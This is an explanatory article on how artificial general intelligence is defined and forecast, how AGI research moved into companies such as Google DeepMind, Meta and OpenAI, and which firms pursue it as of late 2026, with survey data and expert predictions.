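# General AI projects at Google, Meta and other large firms, and whether human-level AI may take decades

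## What is meant by general AI and by human-level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build it, all using neural networks, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the 2010s, leading researchers at such companies usually said human-level AI was decades away. Many of their successors now say it is a few years away, while other researchers and some survey panels still say decades.

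Some of that disagreement is about the technology, but much of it comes from how people define the target. "Human-level AI" loosely means AI that can do what a human mind can do, and attempts to define it more precisely have produced tests of very unequal difficulty. One test requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while another requires machines that can do every task more cheaply than human workers.

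### Networks, compute and language models

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by a connection strength (a weight), adds up the results and passes on a new number. Programmers start the network with random weights, then use a training procedure to adjust them instead of setting them by hand. The procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works out which way to move each weight to shrink the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. After many repetitions, the network does well on examples that weren't in its training. The weights store what the network has learned, and in many current systems they stop changing when training ends.

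Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A larger network increases training compute because it has more weights to adjust, and more data increases it because the weights are adjusted more times.

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and often on images and sound, to predict what comes next. Given the words "the capital of France is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris". To write an answer, the software picks a likely next piece of text, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The training text includes proofs, legal arguments and computer code, and a model that predicts these well can also produce them.

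Language models handle a wide range of tasks, whereas narrow AI does one clearly bounded job. Google's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein better than the world's top scientists can, but it can't write a letter. A language model will attempt a letter, a mathematical proof or a tax question, with uneven results. How well a system works and how many kinds of task it can do are separate, so a definition of general AI has to set a minimum for each.

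### DeepMind's levels of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the company that is now Google DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. By 2023 the term had many meanings, which Legg and his colleagues at DeepMind tried to clarify in *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them.

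Under those principles, AGI depends on what a system can do and doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thinking. Breadth and skill both matter. A system must be able to learn new skills, but it doesn't have to perform physical tasks, though doing so makes it more general. It qualifies once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, and progress should be measured in levels rather than against a single endpoint.

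The levels compare a system's performance with people's. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. Among narrow systems, the chess computer Deep Blue is Exceptional and AlphaFold is Superhuman. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI and rated no general system higher. They think Competent AGI best matches most older definitions of AGI.

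To count as "Competent AGI", a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't list these tasks or say what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

Two researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, had argued that the language models of 2023 already were AGI because they could address almost any subject. Morris and colleagues implicitly required reliability when they replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct isn't yet good enough at those tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose definition they also discuss, explicitly requires reliability comparable to a human's or better, which he would check with tasks such as writing a bug-free program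 of 10,000 lines and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen.

### The cognitive framework of 2026

The levels left open which tasks make up general intelligence. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, offer an answer from psychology and neuroscience. They divide cognition into ten faculties, eight of which are building blocks:

- perception: taking in and processing sensory information
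- generation: producing text, speech, movements or actions on a computer
- attention: focusing on what matters
- learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills
- memory: storing information and retrieving it later
- reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- metacognition: knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions: planning, holding back an impulse, switching approach

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others at once.

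Measurement then takes three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers can't have been in the system's training data, and an outside party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because real-world work relies on abilities that mature late and improve with schooling. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of those people that the system outperforms in each faculty.

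The result is a profile of ten positions. An average would be simpler, but it could hide a serious weakness. Suppose one system outperforms 99% of people in nine faculties and 5% in learning, while another outperforms 90% in all ten. Their averages are nearly equal, at 89.6 and 90. Yet Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They think a system below the human median in any faculty is likely to struggle in at least some settings, while one above the median in every faculty matches at least half the sample. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but even then they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

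The 2023 levels compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, while the 2026 framework compares it with secondary-educated adults in general. A program could draft contracts better than half of all adults and still be far worse than an ordinary lawyer. The newer framework therefore sets a lower human standard for specialist work, but it demands more even performance because a system must meet the standard in every faculty, not just most of them.

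The framework is still a plan for measurement. The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and several faculties lack good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities where the gap in testing is widest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Definitions that start from work

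OpenAI's 2018 charter defines the company's goal, AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because people already measure economic value. Morris and colleagues see two problems with it. Some abilities that are part of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear price. A test based on economic value also seems to require that somebody actually uses the system, so laws or customs could delay "AGI" for years after a machine was able to do the work.

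OpenAI's definition also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, but Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and they take this as a sign that the company didn't have robots in mind. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes more recent principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as less about a future AGI and more about the present.

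AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers, uses a stricter standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the first paper in its series, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Robots that outperformed every surgeon but cost twice as much would not meet this standard for surgery.

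The surveys also use the concept of full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour as fully automated when this is true of every occupation. The survey told respondents to ignore roles where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Before giving a date, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated.

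In the 2023 survey, the average forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour were about 70 years apart. The two should arrive at about the same time, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do whole occupations too. Since experts in the same field gave such different dates for nearly the same question, any date from these surveys needs to be reported with the exact question asked.

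### Two checklists on a forecasting site

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy, defines general AI by a list of concrete feats rather than abstractions like "most work". It has two questions on general AI, and people often quote one as if it were the other.

The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI. An earlier wording, on the Metaculus page *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. A single system has to converse well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that pass as human. It has to score at least 90% on a test of common-sense sentence understanding, and reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams. It also has to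 learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question concerns the "first general AI system". Manifold, another forecasting site, reproduces the criteria in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The conversation becomes a two-hour test, with images and audio allowed, in which judges do their best to expose the machine. The system must average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also follow human-readable instructions to direct a robot in assembling a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car or something equivalent.

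The criteria require a system that can "reliably" pass the conversation test, but one good demonstration is enough, as is a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the whole list. One success would not normally be enough to show that a human employee is reliable at a job.

| Definition | Physical work | Low cost | Reliability | Actual deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | No | No | Yes, as part of performance | No |
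| Burnell and colleagues: ten-faculty profile | In part: motor control is one ability under generation | No; speed is a separate measure | No fixed bar; evaluators report the uncertainty in each score | No, though they want separate tests before any use |
| OpenAI: charter | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated; "highly autonomous" suggests it | Unclear |
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*: HLMI | Yes, as part of "every task" | Yes | Implied by "better" | No |
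| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: full automation of labour | Yes | Yes | Implied by "better" | No |
| Metaculus: weakly general AI | No | No | For the conversation test | No |
| Metaculus, in the copy on Manifold: first general AI system | Yes, the model car | No | In name; one demonstration is enough | No |

### One system, several verdicts

A hypothetical AI system outperforms nearly every mathematician and programmer and talks fluently about any subject. It learns poorly on the job, forgetting what it learned in one assignment by the next, and it has no body.

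It doesn't meet the definitions of HLMI or full automation of labour, because it can't operate on a patient or stock a shelf. It also fails the harder Metaculus question, because it can't assemble the model car. It scores below the human median for learning in the ten-faculty framework, since Burnell and colleagues expect a robust system to retain new skills over time, and this counts as a significant weakness. It may well satisfy the "weakly general" checklist. The only serious obstacle there is the video game, which a system can master in one stretch of practice without keeping the skill afterwards.

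The other verdicts depend on interpretation. Morris and colleagues treat learning new skills as a prerequisite for generality, so on a strict reading the system isn't Competent AGI, but they don't settle whether any particular task is required. Under OpenAI's charter, the system arguably qualifies if work means separate assignments at a desk, but not if it means whole jobs, in which an employee gets better over months.

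Suppose two engineers agree on every prediction about the technology. Both expect a system that meets the weakly general checklist in 2028, lasting on-the-job learning in 2033, and robots cheap and dexterous enough to replace manual workers in 2050. Asked when human-level AI will arrive, one has the checklist in mind and answers 2028, while the other is thinking of full automation of labour and answers 2050. Their answers differ by 22 years only because they define human-level AI differently.

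### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years. The year people quote is usually the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. In a survey, the median may instead be the middle answer given by the group. The range around the median is at least as informative.

In February 2025, the Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median forecast of April 2030. That date alone leaves out most of what the forecasters believed. Together, they gave a one-in-four chance that the system would arrive before October 2026, a one-in-four chance that it would come after April 2038, and a 1.7% chance that it would come after 2199.

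These forecasts also change over time. By the end of October 2025, the median for the same question was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. Those figures appeared beside the companion question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which opened in 2020. If the bounds were again quartiles, the median was less than eight years away, but forecasters collectively gave about a one-in-four chance that the wait would be nearly twenty years or longer.

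Some forecasts also give a year that applies only if the event happens. Suppose an expert thinks human-level AI has a 70% chance of ever arriving and gives 2045 as the median year if it does. The chance of arrival by 2045 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until later than 2045. Quoting 2045 without the condition makes the expert sound more confident than they are.

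The claim that human-level AI "may take decades" means that there is a substantial chance it will take at least twenty years. Counting from October 2026, that puts its arrival in October 2046 or later. A forecaster whose median is in the early 2030s can accept the claim if they still give a large enough probability to arrival that late. Because the weakly general checklist and full automation of labour could be met decades apart, the claim may hold for only one of them.

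## How did general AI become a company project, and who said it would take decades?

Between 2011 and 2022, much of the research on general AI moved from universities into a few companies. Neural networks had long been an unfashionable academic subject. Google began to change that in 2011, when its engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng started a research team called Google Brain. A year later the team trained a large network on 10 million images from YouTube videos, and it learned to recognise cats without anyone telling it which images contained one.

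Also in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. They formed a three-person company, which Google bought the next year. The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2025) puts the price at $44 million.

Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun from New York University in December 2013 to run a new group, Facebook AI Research (FAIR). MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* described deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as a battleground between Google and other large technology companies.

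The next company to be bought, DeepMind, already had general AI as its goal. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, according to Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?* Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, Fortune (2026) reports, and the sale so alarmed the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he decided to start a rival with Sam Altman. The rival, OpenAI, opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

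Companies could offer researchers computing power, data and very high pay, which universities mostly couldn't. Krizhevsky trained the 2012 network on two graphics cards made for video games, which a university could easily afford. A few years later DeepMind ran 30 million games of Go on Google's servers to produce the training data for part of a single system. Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* says only a few technology giants have the computing power that AGI would need. Google and Facebook also held enormous collections of text, photographs and video. OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, paid its research director, Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing.

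Researchers could keep publishing after the move, which probably made it easier. Hassabis said in 2015 that DeepMind published almost everything, and he described the company as a cross between a university and a start-up.

### Two counts of the projects

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, tried to list every active AGI project. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) reported 45, which he found by searching earlier technical surveys, the field's own journal and conference proceedings, two online lists and the web. The institute names the three largest as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic project based in Lausanne.

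Three years later the institute repeated the survey and also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 projects in 37 countries. Of these, 45 (about 62%) were based at least partly in private or publicly traded corporations. The same three projects were among the largest, along with Blue Brain, another academic project in Lausanne.

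Most of the apparent growth came from a wider search. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied that search to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then and that universities had never been as prominent as the first count suggested.

| Where the projects were based | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
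| Publicly traded corporations | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A few projects appear in two rows. The first column uses the classification rules of 2020, so that all three can be compared.

Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that their count of 72 projects is a lower bound, because they relied on public information, mostly in English, and some projects start in secret. Six that were active in 2017 had no public presence that year, so the researchers guess that about six more were hidden in 2020.

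The count also leaves out groups that worked on deep learning without saying they wanted to build AGI, because they would have far outnumbered the rest. This omission matters more for this history, since the 72 projects don't include Google Brain, whose researchers designed the transformer in 2017. Nearly all of today's large language models use this type of network. The number of projects is also a poor guide to the amount of work, because the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

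### What the game-playing systems showed

DeepMind's early work relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Games suited this method because they have scores, and because a small company without much data could generate as much as it wanted by playing them.

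In a February lecture at Oxford, Hassabis (2016) described DeepMind's program for playing old Atari video games. It received only the pixels on the screen, about 30,000 numbers per frame, and the instruction to maximise the score. The researchers didn't specify which object it controlled. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it missed most balls after 100 games. After 300, it played about as well as any person. After another 200, it had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball round the back, a strategy the researchers hadn't known.

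The same program with the same settings learned racing, boxing and submarine games. Deep Blue couldn't have played noughts and crosses unless its programmers had started again. But the Atari program had to learn each game from scratch with a separate network. Hassabis called it a stimulus-response system with little long-term planning. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Metaculus later included in its checklist for weakly general AI, because a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

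AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added planning. A Go player has around 200 possible moves in an average position, far too many for a computer to follow every line of play. DeepMind trained one network on 100,000 games between strong amateurs to predict which moves a good player would consider. The network then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned to estimate who was winning from 30 million positions, each paired with the result of its game. During a match, the first network limited the search to a few sensible moves, and the second let the program judge a line of play without following it to the end of the game.

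AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 the following March. Go players often explain a move by saying that it felt right. AlphaGo had learned something that served the same purpose as that intuition, but it could only play Go.

Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, needed no human games. Given only the rules, it taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it beat the strongest existing programs at all three. The learning method was general across board games, though DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game. Board games also suit this method better than most jobs do, because the rules are fixed, nothing is hidden, the program can simulate any move perfectly, and the result is always clear.

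### Who said "decades", and why

The people who built these systems didn't think human-level AI was close. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) rejected the idea that it was imminent. They thought the remaining problems could be solved but would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power. In November 2015 Hassabis said at the British Museum that human-level general AI was "many decades away", as Bell reported. In the Oxford lecture three months later, after AlphaGo's victory over Fan Hui, he said it was decades away. Suleyman said in December 2016 that general AI was at least a couple of decades away, according to Android Authority's *DeepMind CEO* (2016).

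Hassabis's main technical reason was that deep learning wasn't enough by itself. He expected general AI to also need reinforcement learning, memory and other advances. DeepMind had just begun training programs to navigate three-dimensional mazes, and he described the next goal as roughly the intelligence of a rat.

His remarks weren't careful forecasts, however, since he gave no probabilities and no definition precise enough to test. In both lectures he gave the estimate while arguing that people should start discussing the ethical risks even though the technology was far off. He made the same point in a BBC interview with Ahmed, *Google's Demis Hassabis*. Speakers who want to calm an audience have some reason to stress that the technology is far off. Legg, his colleague at DeepMind, had been more exact in a blog post at the end of 2011, where he gave a probability distribution for human-level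 AI with a mean of 2028, less than two decades away.

LeCun gave more specific reasons. In 2016 most successful networks depended on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, for instance by marking a picture as a dog or a bus. Children learn most of what they know about the world without such labels. In the abstract for a lecture that year, *Deep Unsupervised Learning*, LeCun argued that machines would need to train on natural, unlabelled data to acquire a kind of common sense. The Register (2016) reported that he also thought existing models could recognise things but had trouble with reasoning and planning. Learning without labels would take at least 100 times more computing power than supervised learning.

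LeCun is often quoted as saying that human-level AI was decades away. *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) attributes that view to him, but "decades" is the reporter's word. She quotes him directly as saying that researchers are "still quite far" from AGI.

Ng, who had left Google for the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. In November 2016 he described the technology's limits in the *Harvard Business Review*, writing that almost all recent progress came from programs that turned one kind of input into a simple response. As a rule of thumb, he wrote, such programs could automate mental tasks that take a person less than a second. Hinton gave the most definite date of the four. A November 2015 *New Yorker* profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom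 quotes Hinton as expecting human-level AI "no sooner than 2070".

The journalist Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Hassabis, LeCun, Hinton and Ng, for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked each for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and the average was 2099. Four of the 18 dates fell before 2050. Only the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said 2200, let Ford attach their names to their guesses. The other 16 guesses are anonymous, so readers can't tell from the book whether the people running company laboratories were more optimistic than the rest.

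### GPT-3, Gato and the missing pieces

Researchers overcame the first of LeCun's obstacles within a few years. By 2020 he was promoting self-supervised learning, in which a system makes its own training signal from the data, so nobody has to label anything. For instance, it can hide a word in a sentence and learn to fill the gap. The Next Web (2020) reported that Facebook already relied on the method for translation and for detecting hate speech.

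In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, trained on unlabelled text. Users could give it a new task by typing a few examples. After several English sentences with French translations, it would translate the next one, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate. Unlike the Atari program, which needed new training for every game, GPT-3 could perform thousands of small tasks without any change to its weights.

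GPT-3's abilities were uneven. In OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers perfectly but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right. It scored almost 90% on an older set of common-sense questions about sentences and about 78% on a larger, harder set, on which people score 94%. It also could not keep what it learned from examples in a conversation after the conversation ended.

DeepMind's Gato (2022) extended the approach to actions. A single network with one set of weights played Atari games, captioned images, held conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it reached at least half the score of an expert, usually another program, on more than 450 of them. This countered the complaint that each skill needed its own network. It was weaker evidence of transfer (using skills from one task to learn another), because Gato mostly imitated recorded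 examples of the tasks it was tested on.

By 2022 researchers had largely solved learning without labels, at least for text, and had made real progress on common sense. Skills transferred well between language tasks but much less well between physical ones. Language models were still weak at reasoning and planning, though they have improved a great deal since. Of the items on Hassabis's list, memory has changed least, if memory means retaining new skills after training. LeCun still thinks the main obstacles remain.

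### How earlier predictions turned out

Early AI researchers tended to expect success too soon. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still couldn't in 1985.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to sound exciting but too far off to be quickly proved wrong. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier ones that had already failed.

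The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of machine-learning researchers, re-examined the data and found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column as recording expertise when it recorded something else. Both men accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by occupation, people who worked on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They may know more about it, but people who think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it. The same uncertainty applies to predictions by people who run companies trying to build AGI.

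Hinton made a more recent prediction that was also too optimistic. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, in 2025, *The New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than when he spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only analyzing images. Programs have become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and talk to patients.

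Experts have also been too pessimistic. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo beat a professional about a decade earlier than many experts had expected, including the programmers of rival systems. Language models surprised researchers in the same way. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, told the New Statesman that for most of his 17-year career progress had seemed so slow that it hardly made sense to talk about human-level AI.

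In these cases, experts were too pessimistic about bounded tasks such as Go, while Simon and Hinton were too optimistic about whole occupations. If this holds more widely, forecasts of when AI will complete a list of specific tasks may tend to be too late, and forecasts of when it will automate all labour may tend to be too early. A few famous examples can't establish that, partly because people remember the predictions that failed most badly.

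The "decades" predictions haven't been proved wrong yet. Suleyman's couple of decades end in December 2036, and Hinton's earliest date is 2070. But some of the people who made these predictions stopped believing them long before those dates. Bove (2023) reported in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* that by May 2023, seven and a half years after the "many decades" prediction, Hassabis thought human-level AI could be "just a few years" away.

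## Which firms are building general AI now?

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. A month later, he said that human-level AI could be a few years away. The combined laboratory continued DeepMind's work toward AGI and built the Gemini models that Google needed to compete with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022.

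Most large AI developers now say they are working toward AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and they partly fund this work by selling the models they produce along the way. This makes it hard to tell how much of a company's effort goes into general AI.

### Google

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it. He founded its deep learning team and led work on its Atari program. Before joining, he earned his doctorate in New York under LeCun, according to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*.

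Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He oversees the Gemini models, long-range research and the Gemini app, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He said the change would give him time for long-term strategy and for Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

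Google also lost several prominent researchers that summer. Jeff Dean, a founder of Google Brain, announced that he was leaving to start a company, Discovery Loop, according to Webtekno's *Google DeepMind'ın Başına Bir Türk Geçiyor*. Noam Shazeer, who helped design the transformer, had already gone to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

Mint (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu, in a *Financial Times* interview published on 30 November, said AGI was still DeepMind's guiding ambition after the change in leadership, though he acknowledged that it had no agreed definition. He also attributed Google's faster progress to AI systems that help develop their successors.

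In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Its directors are Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, a Google president. Its launch essay reserves the term AGI for a system with every cognitive ability that people have, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That definition is stricter than "Competent AGI" in the 2023 paper that Legg co-wrote, which required a system to handle only most cognitive tasks. Today's systems don't meet the newer standard, and Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. But the institute's essays don't represent Google's official view, so the company hasn't committed to this definition.

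Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks that autumn. Hydrogen is the fast, free model for everyday use, and Carbon is for the hardest and longest projects. Neon, released in November, sits between them. Google claims that Neon finishes tasks about three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost. There are conflicting accounts of Argon, the first of the four. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* describes Argon as the most powerful model and says it is open only to a limited number of organisations, while The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* describes Neon as Argon's replacement.

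Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, which combines results from tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and ranked third overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. These gaps are too small to show that any of the three companies has a large lead in its public models.

### Meta

Meta has changed course more sharply. LeCun's group, Facebook AI Research, published its work, and Meta's Llama language models were free to download. By the spring of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama's progress. In April he messaged Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for other AI developers. Two days after they spoke, Wang sent him a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place.

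Later that year Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Wang left to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026) points out that he had never overseen the training of a leading model. Zuckerberg was betting on Wang's ability to recruit people and set priorities. The core group that builds the models has fewer than 200 members, probably closer to 100, but it relies on thousands of other Meta engineers and on the company's data centres.

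LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company that would develop world models, which learn how an environment behaves so that a system can predict the results of its actions. He had been Meta's best-known internal critic of language models, the method on which it was spending the most, and had argued for years that they wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence.

The new division's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. Meta designed them as agents, systems that carry out tasks with many steps, such as an insurance claim. They can also keep information about a user from one conversation to the next.

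Zuckerberg told the *Financial Times* that Wonder had brought Meta to the frontier, the level of the best existing models (Forlini, 2026, *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*). The test results mostly support him. Wonder Full came two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*). It scored 57.5% to Opus's 46.3% on one test of long programming tasks, but 59% to Opus's 70.5% on another, which requires rebuilding a whole program from scratch. Meta ran or compiled most of these comparisons itself and cautioned that it might not have set up its rivals' models in the best way.

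On 9 November, Meta released Muse Ember, a small, cheap model for repetitive work such as extracting information from documents. Meta's design has Wonder plan a job and Ember do most of it. Zuckerberg has said that models larger than Wonder are in development, according to Infobae's *Meta ve en Muse el impulsor de la superinteligencia personal* (2026).

### What Meta means by "personal superintelligence"

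Superintelligence usually refers to a level of ability. Zuckerberg uses the word that way when he writes of intelligence "beyond human capacity", but his phrase "personal superintelligence" is mostly about who gets to use it. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he promises each person an "exceptionally capable personal agent that understands you, your goals, and everything you care about". The agent would work around the clock on its owner's health, finances, career and hobbies, and billions of people could use a free version.

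He objects to leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions and thinks its main value will come from invention rather than automating jobs. Some of his examples are modest, such as his own agent, which plans baking recipes with his daughter in mind and orders the ingredients. Others would be much harder to achieve, including AI that spends weeks or months testing scientific hypotheses.

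The essay gives no threshold at which an agent would count as superintelligent, but Meta has an internal "Personal Superintelligence Index" that combines tests of personal and office work. Mint (2026) reported that Ember, the smallest Muse model, scored 46.8 on it, compared with 36.1 for a small Anthropic model. Since a cheap model for routine tasks can do well on the index, it evidently measures usefulness, not superiority to people. Meta could therefore deliver much of what it calls personal superintelligence without meeting the DeepMind Institute's definition of AGI.

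### The other American developers

OpenAI, still led by Sam Altman, has the most explicit commitment to AGI, which its charter has named as the goal since 2018. Meta chose OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for comparison in October, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a newer OpenAI model from another line, was available for comparison by November.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, tends to avoid the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI", but the company's plans are no less ambitious. It applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

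Elon Musk's xAI became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXAI. It develops the Grok models and rents out computing power. Anthropic, a direct competitor, has agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for computing power by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 but also builds its own models under Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. In November 2025 he set up a team to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which would remain under human control and focus on particular problems such as medical diagnosis. This goal is narrower than most definitions of AGI.

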